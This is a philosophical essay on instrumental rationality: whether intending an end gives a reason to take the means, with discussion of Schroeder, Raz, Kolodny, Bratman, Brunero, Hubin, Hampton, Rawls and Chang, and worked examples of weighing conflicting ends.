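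A better way to defend Korsgaard might be to compare the principle to the standard for clocks. Something that never kept time would not be a clock, but one that loses ten minutes a day is still a clock, though a bad one. We use the same standard to decide whether something is a clock and whether it is a good one. If agency is like this, a single violation of the principle is a defect in an agent even though she is still an agent. The comparison explains how one principle could allow lapses and rule out wholesale rejection. It does not settle how many lapses an agent can survive, but there is no exact point at which a faulty clock stops being a clock either. It also leaves open why the agent should care about the defect. A clock that loses time is bad for people who have trains to catch, but the clock itself has no reason to improve. An agent can therefore still ask a milder version of Enoch's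 question, which is why she should be a good agent if she can get by as a mediocre one.

Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, uses Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience to give a counterexample to the claim that a norm must be possible to break. Milgram's volunteers believed that they were giving another person electric shocks, but the shocks were not real. If a volunteer refuses to press the button because he thinks it wrong to hurt innocent people, that norm guides him even though he could not have used the button to hurt the supposed victim.

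Hubin thinks a norm is empty when someone has fitted it to what people were going to do anyway. His example is the king in Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who cannot bear disobedience, so he commands only what is going to happen. Nobody ever disobeys him, but he has no authority. When the prince can't stop yawning, the king orders him to yawn. When the prince asks him to command a sunset, the king looks in an almanac and promises to command one at about twenty to eight.

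On this view, a constitutive principle could guide people even if no agent could reject it wholesale. An ordinary patient takes the tablet *because* it will stop her toothache, and nobody has adjusted the principle afterwards to match what she did. But the test counts against one way of defending the claim that wholesale rejection is impossible. If we say, solely because of what they did, that the minimiser must want to stay ill, that Ann must not mind the pain, and that the rider must have stopped wanting to ride, we are choosing their ends to suit their behaviour. The means-end principle would then have no more authority over them than the king has over the sunset. To treat it as a norm, we need some evidence of people's ends besides the means they take.

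## Whether there is a reason to take the means to one's ends

Suppose we have good evidence that the traveller with five minutes left still intends to go to New York, although he has not decided to buy the ticket he knows he needs. He may admit that his attitudes don't fit together and ask what reason he has to make them fit.

If someone intends to visit New York and it is worth visiting, whatever makes it worth visiting is also a reason for him to buy the ticket. But he would have had that reason even if he had never thought of going. The means-end principle is supposed to apply to him because he *intends* to go. To find out whether intending an end gives anyone a reason to take the means, we have to look at ends that people have no other reason to pursue.

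### Reasons from pointless ends

Schroeder (2005), in *Instrumental Mythology*, considers someone whose end is to count the blades of grass on the White House lawn. She can't do this without security clearance. Whether she has a reason to apply for it depends on a claim that Schroeder calls Schema Detach:

If you have an end and an action is a necessary means to it, there is a reason for you to do that action.

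A reason here is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, and other considerations may outweigh it. So the schema does not imply that the grass-counter *ought* to apply. Most philosophers who write about instrumental reason still reject the schema. If the grass-counter had no reason to apply on Monday, it is hard to believe that she gave herself one on Tuesday by making a silly plan. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, adds that a man who plans to kill an innocent person does not have even a slight reason to buy poison. This is a stricter form of the bootstrapping problem, because a pointless or wicked end apparently can't create even a weak reason, let alone an obligation.

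The wide-scope principle doesn't imply that the grass-counter ought to take the means to her end, since she can comply by giving up her plan. Similarly, in Schroeder's example, if you ought to buy milk and the shop stocks two brands, it doesn't follow that you ought to buy brand A.

Raz argues that reasons work differently from obligations. If you have a reason to buy milk, you have a reason to buy brand A and a reason to buy brand B, though no reason to buy both. Likewise, if there is a reason to avoid means-end incoherence, the grass-counter has a reason to intend to apply, since that is one way to avoid it. She has this reason only because she made the plan. If Raz is right, the wide-scope form does not solve the problem for reasons, though it does for obligations.

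Lee (2025), in *Brunero's Non-Normative Disjunctivism and Means-Ends Reasoning*, describes a further difficulty that John Brunero has raised using the same pattern. Bob plans to kill his colleagues and believes that he must poison them to do it. He could become coherent by giving up this belief. If every way of becoming coherent has a reason in its favour, Bob has a reason to give up a belief that all his evidence supports and that does him no harm.

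Broome denied that a reason to achieve an end is always a reason to take any given means to it. Suppose you have a reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon. Eating the lunch in front of you would achieve this, and so would killing yourself, but Broome thought it obvious that you have no reason at all to kill yourself. In *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005), Raz replied that strong reasons against an action do not show that there are no reasons for it. He allowed that death may not count as a way of not feeling hungry, but he thought that similar examples, such as killing one's aunt to get the bus fare home, could not be answered in the same way.

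This reply is awkward for Raz. If we should distrust our feeling that nobody has any reason to kill an aunt for the bus fare, perhaps we should also distrust our feeling that the murderer has no reason to buy poison.

### Reasons too weak to notice

Schroeder had already drawn that conclusion. He claims that you have a reason to eat your car, which sounds false. The reason, he says, is that the car contains your recommended daily allowance of iron. He adds that this is about as poor as reasons get, and that you would be irrational even to consider it. With these details, the claim sounds a little less implausible. Schroeder's explanation is that people normally mention reasons to help someone decide, so when a person says only that "there is a reason" to do something, we assume that it is worth thinking about. A claim about a very weak reason will therefore sound false even if it is true.

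Schroeder thinks the grass-counter may have a reason to take the means to her end. He compares it to a reason for belief that weakens as you learn more. If you see Tom leave the library with a book under his shirt, you have a reason to believe that he stole it. Learning that he has an identical twin weakens that reason, and learning of a third identical brother weakens it further. If you learn instead that Tom is an actor on a film set, your reason seems to vanish, but Schroeder suggests that it may only have become extremely weak. Likewise, a pointless or wicked end might reduce the reason to take the means almost to nothing without removing it.

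Raz finds this implausible, because some facts cancel reasons altogether. If you release me from a promise to drive you to the station, I no longer have even a slight reason to drive you.

Raz also thinks that Schema Detach misrepresents how people see their own reasons. A sick man takes his medicine because the illness threatens his health, not because getting well is his goal. In Raz's view, my intention to go north is no more a reason to go there than a tree's leaning north is, even though my intention is more likely to make me go.

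Schroeder's best argument for the schema concerns the difference between taking the means and dropping the end. Either will make the traveller coherent, but if he buys the ticket, he seems to have done what his intention required, whereas if he abandons the trip, he has only escaped the requirement. Similarly, someone who has made a promise can keep it or get the other person to release her from it, but only in the first case does she keep her word. The wide-scope principle treats taking the means and dropping the end alike. Raz answers that people usually consider the costs of a goal before adopting it, so when the time comes to take the means, they already think the goal is worth the trouble. He thinks this explains the difference in most cases, and he denies that there is any difference when someone adopted an end without considering the means.

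The car example shows that we can't refute Schema Detach just by saying that the grass-counter obviously has no reason to apply for clearance. It does less to show that she has one. The iron in the car would be good for you in another form, but nothing comparable counts in favour of applying. And if her reason is as weak as your reason to eat your car, she can properly ignore it, which would leave unexplained why means-end incoherence seems such a glaring fault.

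### Raz on reasons and malfunction

Raz imagines a woman who has resolved to buy a certain car. She knows she can't buy it without making an offer, but she cheerfully says she doesn't ever intend to make one. Something has gone wrong, whether or not the car is worth having. Raz explains this without supposing that her end gives her a reason to make an offer.

He thinks that the reasons people usually call instrumental don't depend on anyone's ends. If you have a reason to do something, and no better reason defeats it, you have a reason to follow any one of the plans that would make it possible. Annabel, for example, cares only about her career, and feeding her two-year-old is not one of her ends. She still has a reason to feed the child, so she has a reason to buy food. The grass-counter does have an end, but she has no reason to achieve it and so no reason to take the means.

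According to Raz, the problem with the car buyer is that her rational capacities are not working properly. People normally think their ends are worth pursuing, so they think they have reason to take the means, and a person whose capacities are in order responds to that thought. Her failure to respond is a defect even if it turns out well. For example, a would-be murderer who never gets round to buying the poison is irrational, even though his irrationality prevents a murder.

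Schroeder objects that if it is good to function properly, there must be a reason to do so. Taking the means is one way of functioning properly, so by Raz's own reasoning the murderer would have a reason to buy the poison. Raz answers that a capacity can be valuable without every use of it being valuable. Hearing is valuable because of what it often lets us learn and enjoy, but some sounds are not worth hearing. We also don't decide to use our rational capacities, any more than we decide to hear. A father who needs milk for his baby has a reason to go to the shop because he will get milk there. It would be odd if he also went to avoid being irrational.

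This seems right about the father, and it lets Raz say that the murderer is malfunctioning but has no reason to stop. The traveller can therefore accept everything Raz says and still do nothing about it if his trip is pointless.

Raz later denied that people are always irrational when they fail to intend a means they believe necessary. He describes a smoker who wants to quit and believes the only way is to stop all at once and drink a glass of water whenever the craving comes. The smoker hasn't yet formed the intention to do this, because he is still working up the nerve. Raz thinks he is not yet irrational. Raz may be right, but the smoker doesn't believe he has to form the intention *now*, so he is not means-end incoherent in the strict sense. The case counts against looser versions of the principle.

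### Whether there is a distinct instrumental rationality

Raz's title refers to his further claim that no special standard governs the relation between means and ends. Suppose a lecturer cares about teaching well and believes this requires detailed comments on essays, but is too self-indulgent to write them. He fails to take the means to his end. Another lecturer believes he ought to care about teaching well but, out of the same self-indulgence, fails to adopt that end. Raz thinks both are weak-willed and fall short of the same standard. Chronic dithering can also keep people from taking the means to an end or from adopting an end at all.

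This helps explain how Sylvan can drop instrumental rationality and keep other structural demands. If some general demand already explains what is wrong with the traveller, a separate rule about means and ends adds nothing. An obvious candidate is the demand to intend to do what one believes one ought to do, which applies equally to both lecturers.

Sobel (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet*, doubts that Raz's examples justify such a dramatic conclusion. Sobel suggests that if people make the same mistake with means and with ends, we could widen our idea of instrumental rationality so that failing to take one's own advice about which ends to adopt also violates it. Raz calls this playing with words, and points out that someone who dithers has not given herself any advice.

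Sobel's comparison with logic is a better argument. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. People who disagree about the premises can still agree that an argument is valid. In the same way, people who disagree about whether an end is worth pursuing can agree that someone is pursuing it badly. Even if the line between means and ends isn't deep, there is a real difference between failing to act on one's own outlook and having a poor outlook.

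He also describes a case that is hard to explain without a rule about means. You think it would be crazy to go to a party, but you decide to go anyway. If you are going, you should bring beer, and you forget. You have made a practical mistake, but you haven't failed to respond to anything you consider worthwhile, since you don't think the party is worth going to. Forgetting is an excuse, so the case is stronger if you remember that you can't get in without beer, still intend to go, and don't intend to bring any. You don't believe that you ought to bring beer, because you believe that you ought to stay at home. You therefore violate the general demand to intend what you believe you ought to do only by intending to go, and that demand doesn't explain what is wrong with intending to go without intending to bring beer.

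### Why coherence seems binding

If there is no reason to be coherent, we need to explain why nearly everyone feels that there is. Niko Kolodny offered an explanation in *Why Be Rational?* (2005). Suppose you believe that the forecast gives you conclusive reason to take an umbrella. Rationality then requires you to intend to take it. You think about the rain, not about making your intentions match your beliefs about your reasons. It seems to you that you have a reason to do what rationality requires, and if your belief is true, you do. But someone who knows that the forecast was for another city can see that you don't. On Kolodny's view, the demand to be rational seems binding because we already believe we have reasons to do what it requires, and it has no authority beyond that of those apparent reasons. He also challenged anyone who thinks there is always a reason to be rational to state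 what it is.

The explanation works well for the traveller if he thinks his trip is worth taking, since he will then think he has a reason to buy the ticket. It works less well for the partygoer. Wallace (2005), in *Comment on Raz*, points out that people feel pressure to take the means even to ends they don't endorse. Someone who has decided to go to the party against her better judgement may still be uneasy about arriving empty-handed, even though she does not believe she has conclusive reason to be there.

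Wallace thinks this unease comes from a conflict among her beliefs, the cognitivist explanation that Brunero criticised. Raz replies that a conflict among beliefs shows only that one of them is false, and that this is not always a reason to change any of them. In the ancient paradox of the heap, for example, each premise is very plausible. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, yet a million grains are a heap. These can't all be true, but we would be foolish to give them all up until someone finds the mistake. In the traveller's case we know where the mistake is. If Wallace is right, the traveller falsely believes the trip is still possible. Raz remarks that this does him little harm, because someone who doesn't intend to take the means won't waste effort on the trip.

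Wallace answers that noticing an inconsistency is at least a reason to re-examine the beliefs involved, and that the traveller can remove this one at will by deciding to buy the ticket. This shows that the traveller can become consistent, but it doesn't explain why he should, which was Raz's question.

Raz's own explanation of the unease is that even people who act against their better judgement see some value in what they do. A man who guzzles chocolate likes the taste, so he thinks he has some reason to eat it and some reason to unwrap it. The partygoer may likewise expect a little fun. This makes her unease less puzzling. But she thinks her reasons for staying at home are stronger, so it is still unclear why the missing beer should trouble her more than the thought that she shouldn't be going.

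### Bratman's reason and the smoker who cannot stop

Michael Bratman tried to meet Kolodny's challenge by identifying a reason to take the means to one's ends. He argued that people have a reason to govern their own lives, and that a person can do so only if there is some answer to where she stands. Someone who intends to go to New York but will not intend to buy a ticket has no clear position on the trip. So when she is capable of governing herself, she has a reason to be means-end coherent.

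The means-end principle needs a reason that, like this one, doesn't depend on the merits of the particular trip. But this reason makes the bootstrapping problem harder to avoid. If Raz is right about how reasons spread to the ways of satisfying them, the murderer has a reason to buy poison, because that would be one way of knowing his own mind. Bratman could say, with Schroeder, that this reason is trivial compared with the reasons against murder, or he could deny that reasons spread in this way.

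Bratman answers Kieran Setiya's objection about ends that can't be given up by limiting the reason to be coherent to people who can govern themselves. In one version of the objection, a man can change neither his intention to smoke nor his belief that he must buy cigarettes to do it, and he does not intend to buy any. This leads to the unwelcome conclusion that he ought to intend to buy them, even if smoking is killing him. Bratman would say that a man who can't give up such an intention isn't governing himself, so the reason to be coherent doesn't apply to him.

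According to Lee, Brunero replied with an example modelled on those of the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In it, a meddler wants the man to smoke. The meddler does nothing as long as the man intends to smoke, but if the man decided not to, the meddler would step in and make the decision ineffective. The man therefore cannot drop his intention, but he never tries to and nobody interferes, so he seems to govern himself as well as any other smoker. Bratman's reason should then apply, and Setiya's unwelcome conclusion follows again.

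Lee, who thinks that people always ought to be means-end coherent, answers instead that the smoker ought to buy cigarettes only if he ought to smoke, and that if he has lung cancer he can deny that he ought to smoke. But Setiya's argument assumes only that the smoker ought to be coherent and has only one way of becoming so, not that he ought to smoke. Lee also allows that it might be more reasonable for the man to stay incoherent than to smoke. That is sensible, but it suggests that other reasons can outweigh any reason to be coherent, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that people *always* ought to be coherent.

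### Brunero's irrationality without reasons

Lee reports that Brunero, in *Instrumental Rationality* (2020), accepts that means-end coherence is a genuine requirement of rationality but denies that there need be any reason to comply with it. His explanation starts from the functions of belief and intention. A belief is supposed to be true, and an intention is supposed to control action. The traveller intends to go to New York and believes that he will go only if he intends to buy a ticket, but he doesn't intend to buy one. At least one of these two attitudes must fail at its function, because he won't go if his belief is true, and his belief is false if he goes.

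Functions of this kind do not create reasons. A liver that fails in its function of filtering the blood is defective, but nobody thinks it has ignored a reason. Brunero treats a failed intention similarly. He also explains, without appealing to people's beliefs about reasons, why they feel pressure to be coherent. Intending an end, unlike merely hoping for it, partly consists in feeling such pressure when someone points out that one doesn't intend the means. This explanation covers the partygoer, whom Kolodny's seemed to miss, because she intends to go even though she thinks she shouldn't.

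The appeal to guaranteed failure needs some refinement. An author may believe every sentence in her book and also believe that the book contains a mistake. At least one of her beliefs must be false, but she seems modest rather than irrational. Brunero's explanation is more convincing for small and obvious conflicts like the traveller's than for conflicts spread over hundreds of beliefs.

To show that people needn't have reason to be coherent, Brunero describes Professor Henri Liable, who means well but never finishes his administrative work. His head of department is good at reading people and has learned to give such work to others. Henri plans to have his new course certified and knows that this requires contacting some administrators, but he does not intend to contact them. The head can tell that his plan is sincere, which earns him her goodwill, and his lack of intention to contact the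 administrators helps keep future chores away. He is better off remaining incoherent than he would be if he gave up the plan or formed the intention to contact them.

Lee replies that none of this protects Henri from criticism. He could reason as follows: "I shall visit Venice. Buying a ticket is necessary for visiting Venice. So I shall buy a ticket." Intentions are not true or false, but they succeed or fail, and the intention to visit Venice can't succeed unless the intention to buy a ticket does. Lee concludes that the reasoning is valid in much the same way as an ordinary deduction. Someone who has the first intention and refuses the second violates a valid rule, and the rule is valid whether or not he profits from violating it. Others may therefore criticise him, and he can't answer them by saying there is no reason to be coherent. Lee adds that being open to this criticism gives every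 rational agent a reason to comply, just as people who want to avoid criticism for rudeness have a reason to follow etiquette. Unlike the rules of etiquette, the rules of rationality apply to everyone.

Henri is open to criticism, and Brunero can agree, because he thinks Henri is irrational. The dispute is over whether the criticism gives Henri a reason to change. A wish to avoid criticism gives him only a weak reason, and his colleagues are already doing his chores. It also seems backwards, since we normally hope people will change because the criticism is right, not to make the critics stop. The rule about Venice describes which intentions can succeed together. Like Carroll's Tortoise, someone can accept that as true and still ask what to do about it.

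### Korsgaard's dilemma

Kolodny and Brunero doubt that there is any reason to be coherent, but they allow that people have other reasons. Humeans hold that all of an agent's reasons depend on what she desires or values. Korsgaard argued that they can't explain even the reason to take the means to one's ends. If a person's ends are whatever she actually pursues, then whatever she does counts as pursuing her ends, and the instrumental principle can't guide her. To avoid this, a Humean might distinguish what the person "really wants" from what she actually pursues. But then the Humean must hold that she *ought* to pursue what she really wants. That is a norm about which ends to pursue, so the Humean has relied on more than instrumental rationality.

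Hubin thinks a Humean can easily draw the distinction. His example is Amelia, who keeps making remarks that start quarrels with her overbearing mother. She makes the remarks deliberately, but she isn't trying to start a quarrel and would much prefer not to have one, so a Humean can tell her to keep quiet. Only someone who identifies preferences with choices, as the doctrine of revealed preference does, would have to say that she wants the quarrels.

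A Humean can also criticise what Amelia pursues. Suppose she tries to keep the peace, hoping that her mother will soften and their relationship will become healthier, but her mother will change only if Amelia stands up to her. Amelia should then stop pursuing harmony, because it won't get her what she values for its own sake.

Even what Amelia values for its own sake is open to a kind of criticism. If the healthy relationship is hopeless, and she will keep spending time on it that her other ends need as long as she values it, then she has a reason to stop valuing it if she can. A Humean can't say that the end is irrational in itself, but Hubin thinks that demanding that Humeans say so would assume that they are wrong.

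None of this explains why Amelia has any reason to pursue what she values. The American philosopher Warren Quinn raised this problem with the example of a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. The man doesn't want to hear music or the news. Quinn couldn't see how this disposition gave the man any reason to turn on a radio, even one within easy reach. If desires are only dispositions to act, it is unclear why they should give anyone a reason to act.

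Hubin agrees about the radios, but he denies that valuing something is only being disposed to do it. People are disposed to fall asleep in department meetings, for example, but they don't value doing so. He suspects that adding more to the disposition would not satisfy Quinn. Even if the man also felt pleasure when a radio came on and regretted the ones he had missed, we could still ask whether he has a reason to turn on the next one.

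### Hubin's groundless norms

Hubin's reply to this question draws on the philosophy of law. A parking regulation is legally valid because a council made it using powers that a more basic law gave it. If we keep asking what makes each law valid, we eventually reach the most basic rule of the legal system. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen said we must presuppose that this rule is valid. H. L. A. Hart, an English legal philosopher, thought it was a mistake to ask whether the basic rule is valid, because it is neither valid nor invalid. People in the society accept it, and calling any other law valid means that it meets the tests the basic rule lays down. Hart compared the rule to the metal bar in Paris that once defined the metre, which could not itself be correct or incorrect.

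Hubin thinks that what Amelia values has the same role. An action is rationally advisable for her if it stands in the right relation to what she values. Her values are facts about her psychology, neither advisable nor inadvisable in themselves. They can make an action advisable without the backing of a further norm, because being advisable in this sense just *is* serving what she values. The Humean therefore doesn't need the extra norm that Korsgaard argued he must accept.

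The drawback is that "advisable" means less than many people would like. A person can admit that he has a legal reason to do something and rightly think it unimportant. Hubin accepts that the same is true of instrumental reasons, and says that he would urge people with Nazi values to act against their instrumental reasons. This also makes bootstrapping much less troubling. If the grass-counter really values her end, she has a reason to apply for clearance, but only in the sense that applying would serve that end, and it does not follow that she should apply.

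Hubin has a good answer to Korsgaard, but the traveller could fairly complain that it doesn't answer him. Being told that he has a reason to buy a ticket teaches him only that the ticket would serve his end, which he already knew. If he asks why that should matter to him, Hubin can point out that the end is his own, whereas he may never have accepted a legal system that applies to him. But Hubin admits that "Disinterest cannot be refuted" and that people are free to find questions about rational advisability uninteresting.

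## Putting ends in order

An agent who follows the means-end principle may still get no guidance from it when she has two ends and can't pursue both effectively. Suppose Vera has the summer off. She wants to pass her driving test and learn enough Portuguese to talk to her husband's family, both by September. If she stays at home and takes driving lessons and an evening class in Portuguese, she has a 0.9 chance of passing the test and a 0.1 chance of learning enough Portuguese. If she spends the summer in Lisbon, her chances are 0.2 and 0.6.

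Neither plan is necessary for either end, so the means-end principle doesn't favour either plan. The principle wouldn't determine which end to keep even if she could pass the test only by staying and learn Portuguese only by going. She would then have to give up at least one end, but she would comply equally well by giving up either.

To get an answer, Vera needs weights. Let passing the test have weight 1 and learning Portuguese weight *w*, and suppose that achieving both is worth 1 + *w*. Then:

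staying at home scores 0.9 + 0.1*w*;

going to Lisbon scores 0.2 + 0.6*w*.

The scores are equal when 0.7 = 0.5*w*, which gives *w* = 1.4. She does better to stay if *w* is below 1.4 and to go if it is above. So she needs to know roughly how much more one end matters than the other, as well as which matters more. If *w* is 1.2, for example, Portuguese matters more to her than driving, but staying scores 1.02 and Lisbon only 0.92.

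Without weights on her ends, neither plan is required, but some plans are still mistakes. A worse language school in Lisbon, with chances of 0.2 and 0.5, would be a bad choice however much she cares about either end, as long as she cares about Portuguese at all.

### What Rawls's principles settle

In his *Lectures on the History of Moral Philosophy*, the political philosopher John Rawls listed five principles that people use in reasoning about their own affairs, each holding other things equal. Two concern means and are to adopt the most effective means to one's ends and to select the more probable alternative. One concerns belief and is to acquire reasonable beliefs about one's ends. The other two concern order and are to prefer the greater good and to set priorities among one's objectives when they conflict. Rawls simply listed these principles, because he thought people did not agree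 on the best definition of practical rationality. The list therefore contains no argument against leaving out the two principles about order.

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, worked out how far we can rank plans using only the simplest principles. The principle of effective means requires us to achieve an objective with as few means as possible, or as fully as possible with the means we have. Under the principle of inclusiveness, one plan is better than another if it achieves all the other's aims and at least one more. For example, if you can do everything in Paris that you wanted to do in Rome, and something else you want to do, the principle favours Paris. The principle of greater likelihood favours a plan that makes us more likely to achieve some aims and no less likely to achieve the others.

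Rawls called these "counting principles", because an agent can apply them without judging how much she wants each thing. They can rank plans but not ends. Vera can use them to rule out the worse language school, but not to choose between Lisbon and home.

Vera may be able to avoid weighing her ends. On Rawls's reading, Hume's account of deliberation allows two other ways of dealing with a conflict, which Rawls called specifying and scheduling. Vera might specify her aim more closely and decide that chatting about food and the weather would be enough. Or she might reschedule and take the driving test next spring. Many everyday conflicts probably end in one of these ways. But Vera will have to decide which end matters more if her husband's grandmother may not live until next summer and a job that starts in September requires a licence.

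The formal principle of choosing the plan with the greatest expected balance of satisfaction seems to give an answer every time. Rawls objected that it gives no procedure for making up one's mind, since the agent must still judge how important her ends are relative to one another. In Vera's case, the principle gives the formula above but no value for *w*.

Rawls, adapting an idea from Henry Sidgwick, proposed that the rational plan is the one the agent would choose if she knew all the relevant facts and had carefully imagined carrying out each plan. This at least suggests how Vera might look for *w*. She can picture sitting silently through another family dinner, or waiting for the bus in the rain for another year. But Rawls assumed that after such reflection the agent could compare any two plans and say which she preferred or that she was indifferent. He did not try to show that someone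 who can't do this is irrational.

### Hume on the lesser good

Hume seems to deny that reason requires anyone to act on an ordering of ends. He wrote that it is no more contrary to reason to prefer "my own acknowledg'd lesser good to my greater" than to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of a finger. The remark about the lesser good is more or less radical depending on what he meant by "good".

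Hume may have meant long-term interest when he wrote of a person's greater good. Rawls points out that Hume equated good and evil with pleasure and pain, and described a "general appetite to good", a calm desire that moves people to provide for their future needs. On this reading, a man prefers his lesser good if he stays at a party knowing that he will suffer more the next day than he will enjoy the evening. He cares more about tonight. Anyone who thinks reason requires prudence will disagree with Hume, but his view is consistent.

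"Greater good" could instead mean what the person values more. Hume would then be saying that someone can knowingly prefer what serves the end he cares about less. According to Finlay, Jean Hampton read the passage in roughly this way and accused Hume of directly contradicting himself about whether people can fail to take the means to their ends. The charge has some basis, because Hume also held that our desires for means depend on our beliefs about what they will achieve. If those desires always followed our beliefs, nobody could see that one action served his preferred end better and still prefer a different action.

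Finlay calls Hampton's reading uncharitable, and Hume's wording supports Finlay. Hume says the person has "a more ardent affection" for the lesser good, so "lesser" can't mean that the person feels less strongly about it. It more naturally means that the good serves the person's long-term interest less.

Even if Hume meant what a person values, he could avoid the contradiction. He distinguished calm passions from violent ones and said that people in whom the calm ones prevail have "strength of mind". A drinker might have a settled, calm preference for sobriety and a violent craving for gin. We could say that he values sobriety more, although the craving moves him more. When he drinks, he lacks strength of mind, which Hume would count as a weakness of character but not a failure of reason.

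Rawls also asked whether the general appetite to good works as a principle that people apply or only as a force that acts on them. The principle would be roughly to give each future pleasure and pain its proper weight, allowing for how likely it is. Someone who accepted this could look back and think she had been foolish to neglect her old age. Rawls concluded that Hume described only a force. It leads most people to save for later, but someone in whom it is weak hasn't violated any principle.

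### Whether an ordering needs a norm

Hampton (1998), in *The Authority of Reason*, argued that instrumental reasons need objective authority. In the chapter *Instrumental Reasons*, she traced the appeal of instrumentalism partly to the wish for an account of reason that fits with science, which recognises no ends that everyone is rationally compelled to pursue. She argued that instrumental theories also depend on a norm of the kind their defenders hope to avoid.

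Vera has more than one end, so which plan best serves them depends on how she ranks them, and she may rank them in several ways. At the bus stop, she thinks nothing matters more than learning to drive. At dinner with her husband's family, she most wants to speak Portuguese. When she calmly considers the next ten years, she ranks her ends a third way. A theory that recommends a plan to her has to specify which ranking counts as her good. An instrumental norm can't do this, because it recommends means only once her good is fixed. Hampton therefore concluded that any instrumental theory needs a norm that is not itself instrumental.

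Elijah Millgram's *Practical Nihilism* describes a related argument by Korsgaard, who also thinks that the instrumental principle cannot stand alone. She holds that any argument for moving from no practical requirements to an instrumental one can be turned into an argument for further requirements.

A Humean can reply that an ordering is just one more fact about what the agent wants. Vera wants one of two things more than the other, and by a certain amount. *Instrumentalism* (Fehige 2001) gives an account of desire that would support this reply. Roughly, a person desires something if she would be pleased when she thought about it fully and vividly, and the stronger the pleasure, the stronger the desire. On this view *w* depends on how Vera would feel about each prospect, so we need no norm to establish it.

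But Fehige has to decide *which* feelings count, since a drug might make Vera enthusiastic about anything, and a bad mood might spoil a thought she would normally enjoy. He suggests asking how she would feel in a cool hour, when she was sober, awake and undistracted. He acknowledges that such questions "call for legislation", and that we can adjust the details so that the concept of desire suits our account of rationality. Hampton could fairly answer that this legislation introduces the norm. If Vera is at the bus stop and asks why she should defer to how she would feel in a cool hour, a definition of desire gives her no reason to.

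The Humean reply works well if all of Vera's orderings put *w* on the same side of 1.4, because then it doesn't matter which ordering counts. If they disagree, the Humean can accept Hampton's extra norm or say that neither plan is best for her overall. Many people would find the second answer disappointing, but it is consistent. Finlay's response to the general form of the argument is similar. If we can't state a coherent instrumental norm without assuming further norms, he would rather conclude that there is no instrumental norm. Hampton's argument is therefore strong against anyone who claims that instrumental reason always yields a recommendation, but weaker against Hume, who made no such claim.

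### Acting against an ordering

Suppose Vera does have a settled ordering, on which Portuguese matters twice as much as driving. Lisbon then scores 1.4 and staying at home scores 1.1. She knows this and stays at home anyway, because she can't face the packing.

She doesn't violate the means-end principle, and nothing is wrong with her beliefs. But her choice doesn't fit her ordering of her ends, just as taking the worse drug doesn't fit the other woman's wish to recover. If "irrational" means incoherent, this is the clearest case for calling an agent irrational when she has put her ends in order. An observer may suspect that her real *w* is below 1.4, but that is less likely if she spends July wishing she had gone and would advise a friend with the same priorities to go.

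### Orderings that change with mood

Suppose that Vera always acts on her ordering, but the ordering keeps changing. In June *w* is 1, so she stays at home and starts driving lessons. In July it rises to 2, so she drops the lessons and flies to Lisbon. Her choices never conflict with the ordering she has at the time. But half a summer of each might leave her with a 0.4 chance of passing the test and a 0.2 chance of learning enough Portuguese. Staying at home throughout would have been better if *w* is below 5, and going to Lisbon at the start would have been better if *w* is above 0.5. So whatever weight she settles on in September, she will think that another plan would have been better. Tossing a coin in June to choose between the two plans would have made both chances higher, at 0.55 and 0.35.

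Changing one's priorities is not wrong in itself. If Vera's mother-in-law fell ill in July, Vera might have good reason to care more about Portuguese. But it is a problem if her priorities change for no reason, especially if she could have predicted the change. If she knew in June that she would waver, even by her June ordering she should have taken precautions, perhaps by booking a test that she couldn't cancel.

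Hume thought that whole cities could be inconstant in this way. As Rawls retells one of Hume's examples, the Athenian commander Themistocles had a secret plan to burn a fleet belonging to Athens's allies. The assembly knew only that the plan was highly advantageous and highly unjust, and rejected it. Hume believed the assembly would have approved if its members had heard the details and vividly imagined the fleet destroyed. The advantage would have been the same, but a general description of an advantage moves people less than a detailed one.

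Rawls thought that a rational person should be able to affirm her plan at every stage of her life, so that she has no complaint later about what she did. Someone who doesn't care how she will later view her present actions "does not see himself as one enduring individual". This explains what is wrong with Vera if she already cares about her life as a whole. If she doesn't, Rawls can call her irresponsible towards herself, but it is less clear that her attitudes at any one time fail to cohere.

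Millgram considers people who go further and always do whatever feels most urgent. His extreme example is drivers whose jeeps break down in the Sahara. As they dry out, drinking becomes more and more urgent, until they drink the motor oil, battery fluid and radiator fluid, which will poison them and won't quench their thirst. They have lost sight of why drinking is desirable, which is that it normally hydrates us. Millgram thinks urgency is such a bad way to decide what to do next that nobody could get by using it all the time.

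The drivers are an odd example of bad *ordering*, though, because they are right to put hydration above everything else. Their mistake is to feel an urgent need to drink whether or not drinking will hydrate them. Millgram also mentions students who stay up all night before a deadline, and they are a better example. Each evening something else felt more pressing than the essay, so they left it until the last night, when it felt more pressing than sleep. Millgram allows that this doesn't rule out using the strengths of our desires in a more sophisticated way to set priorities, although he has argued elsewhere that such methods run into a related problem.

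### Ends that resist comparison

Vera might also think long and calmly about her two ends and still find that neither matters more. That need not mean they matter equally. If the two plans were equal for her, any small improvement to one should settle the matter. Suppose a better instructor raises her chance of passing the test from 0.9 to 0.92. With *w* at 1.4, staying at home would now score 1.06 and Lisbon 1.04, so she should stay. But she may well find the choice just as hard as before, in which case no single value of *w* describes her.

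This is an instance of the small-improvement argument, which Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, applies to hard choices such as the one between careers in accounting and skydiving. Raising the accountant's salary slightly needn't make accounting the better career, so the two careers were not equally good before the raise. Philosophers have usually assumed that two things are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang calls this assumption the trichotomy thesis and rejects it. She thinks things can compare in a fourth way, by being "on a par".

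Chang uses what she calls the chaining argument to show that such careers are comparable. A miserable career in skydiving, with constant injuries and hardly any pay, is clearly worse than accounting, so the two are comparable. A series of small improvements could turn that miserable career into the attractive one we started with. It seems that one small improvement can't make comparable things incomparable, so the attractive career must be comparable with accounting too.

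This looks suspiciously like the paradox of the heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that it relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". Chang anticipated the objection and denied that the phrase is vague, but Elson thinks her defence fails. *Parity and Comparability* also raises a concern about this step. The small-improvement argument seems more secure than the chaining argument, but one can resist it too by holding that Vera has an exact *w* and doesn't know what it is.

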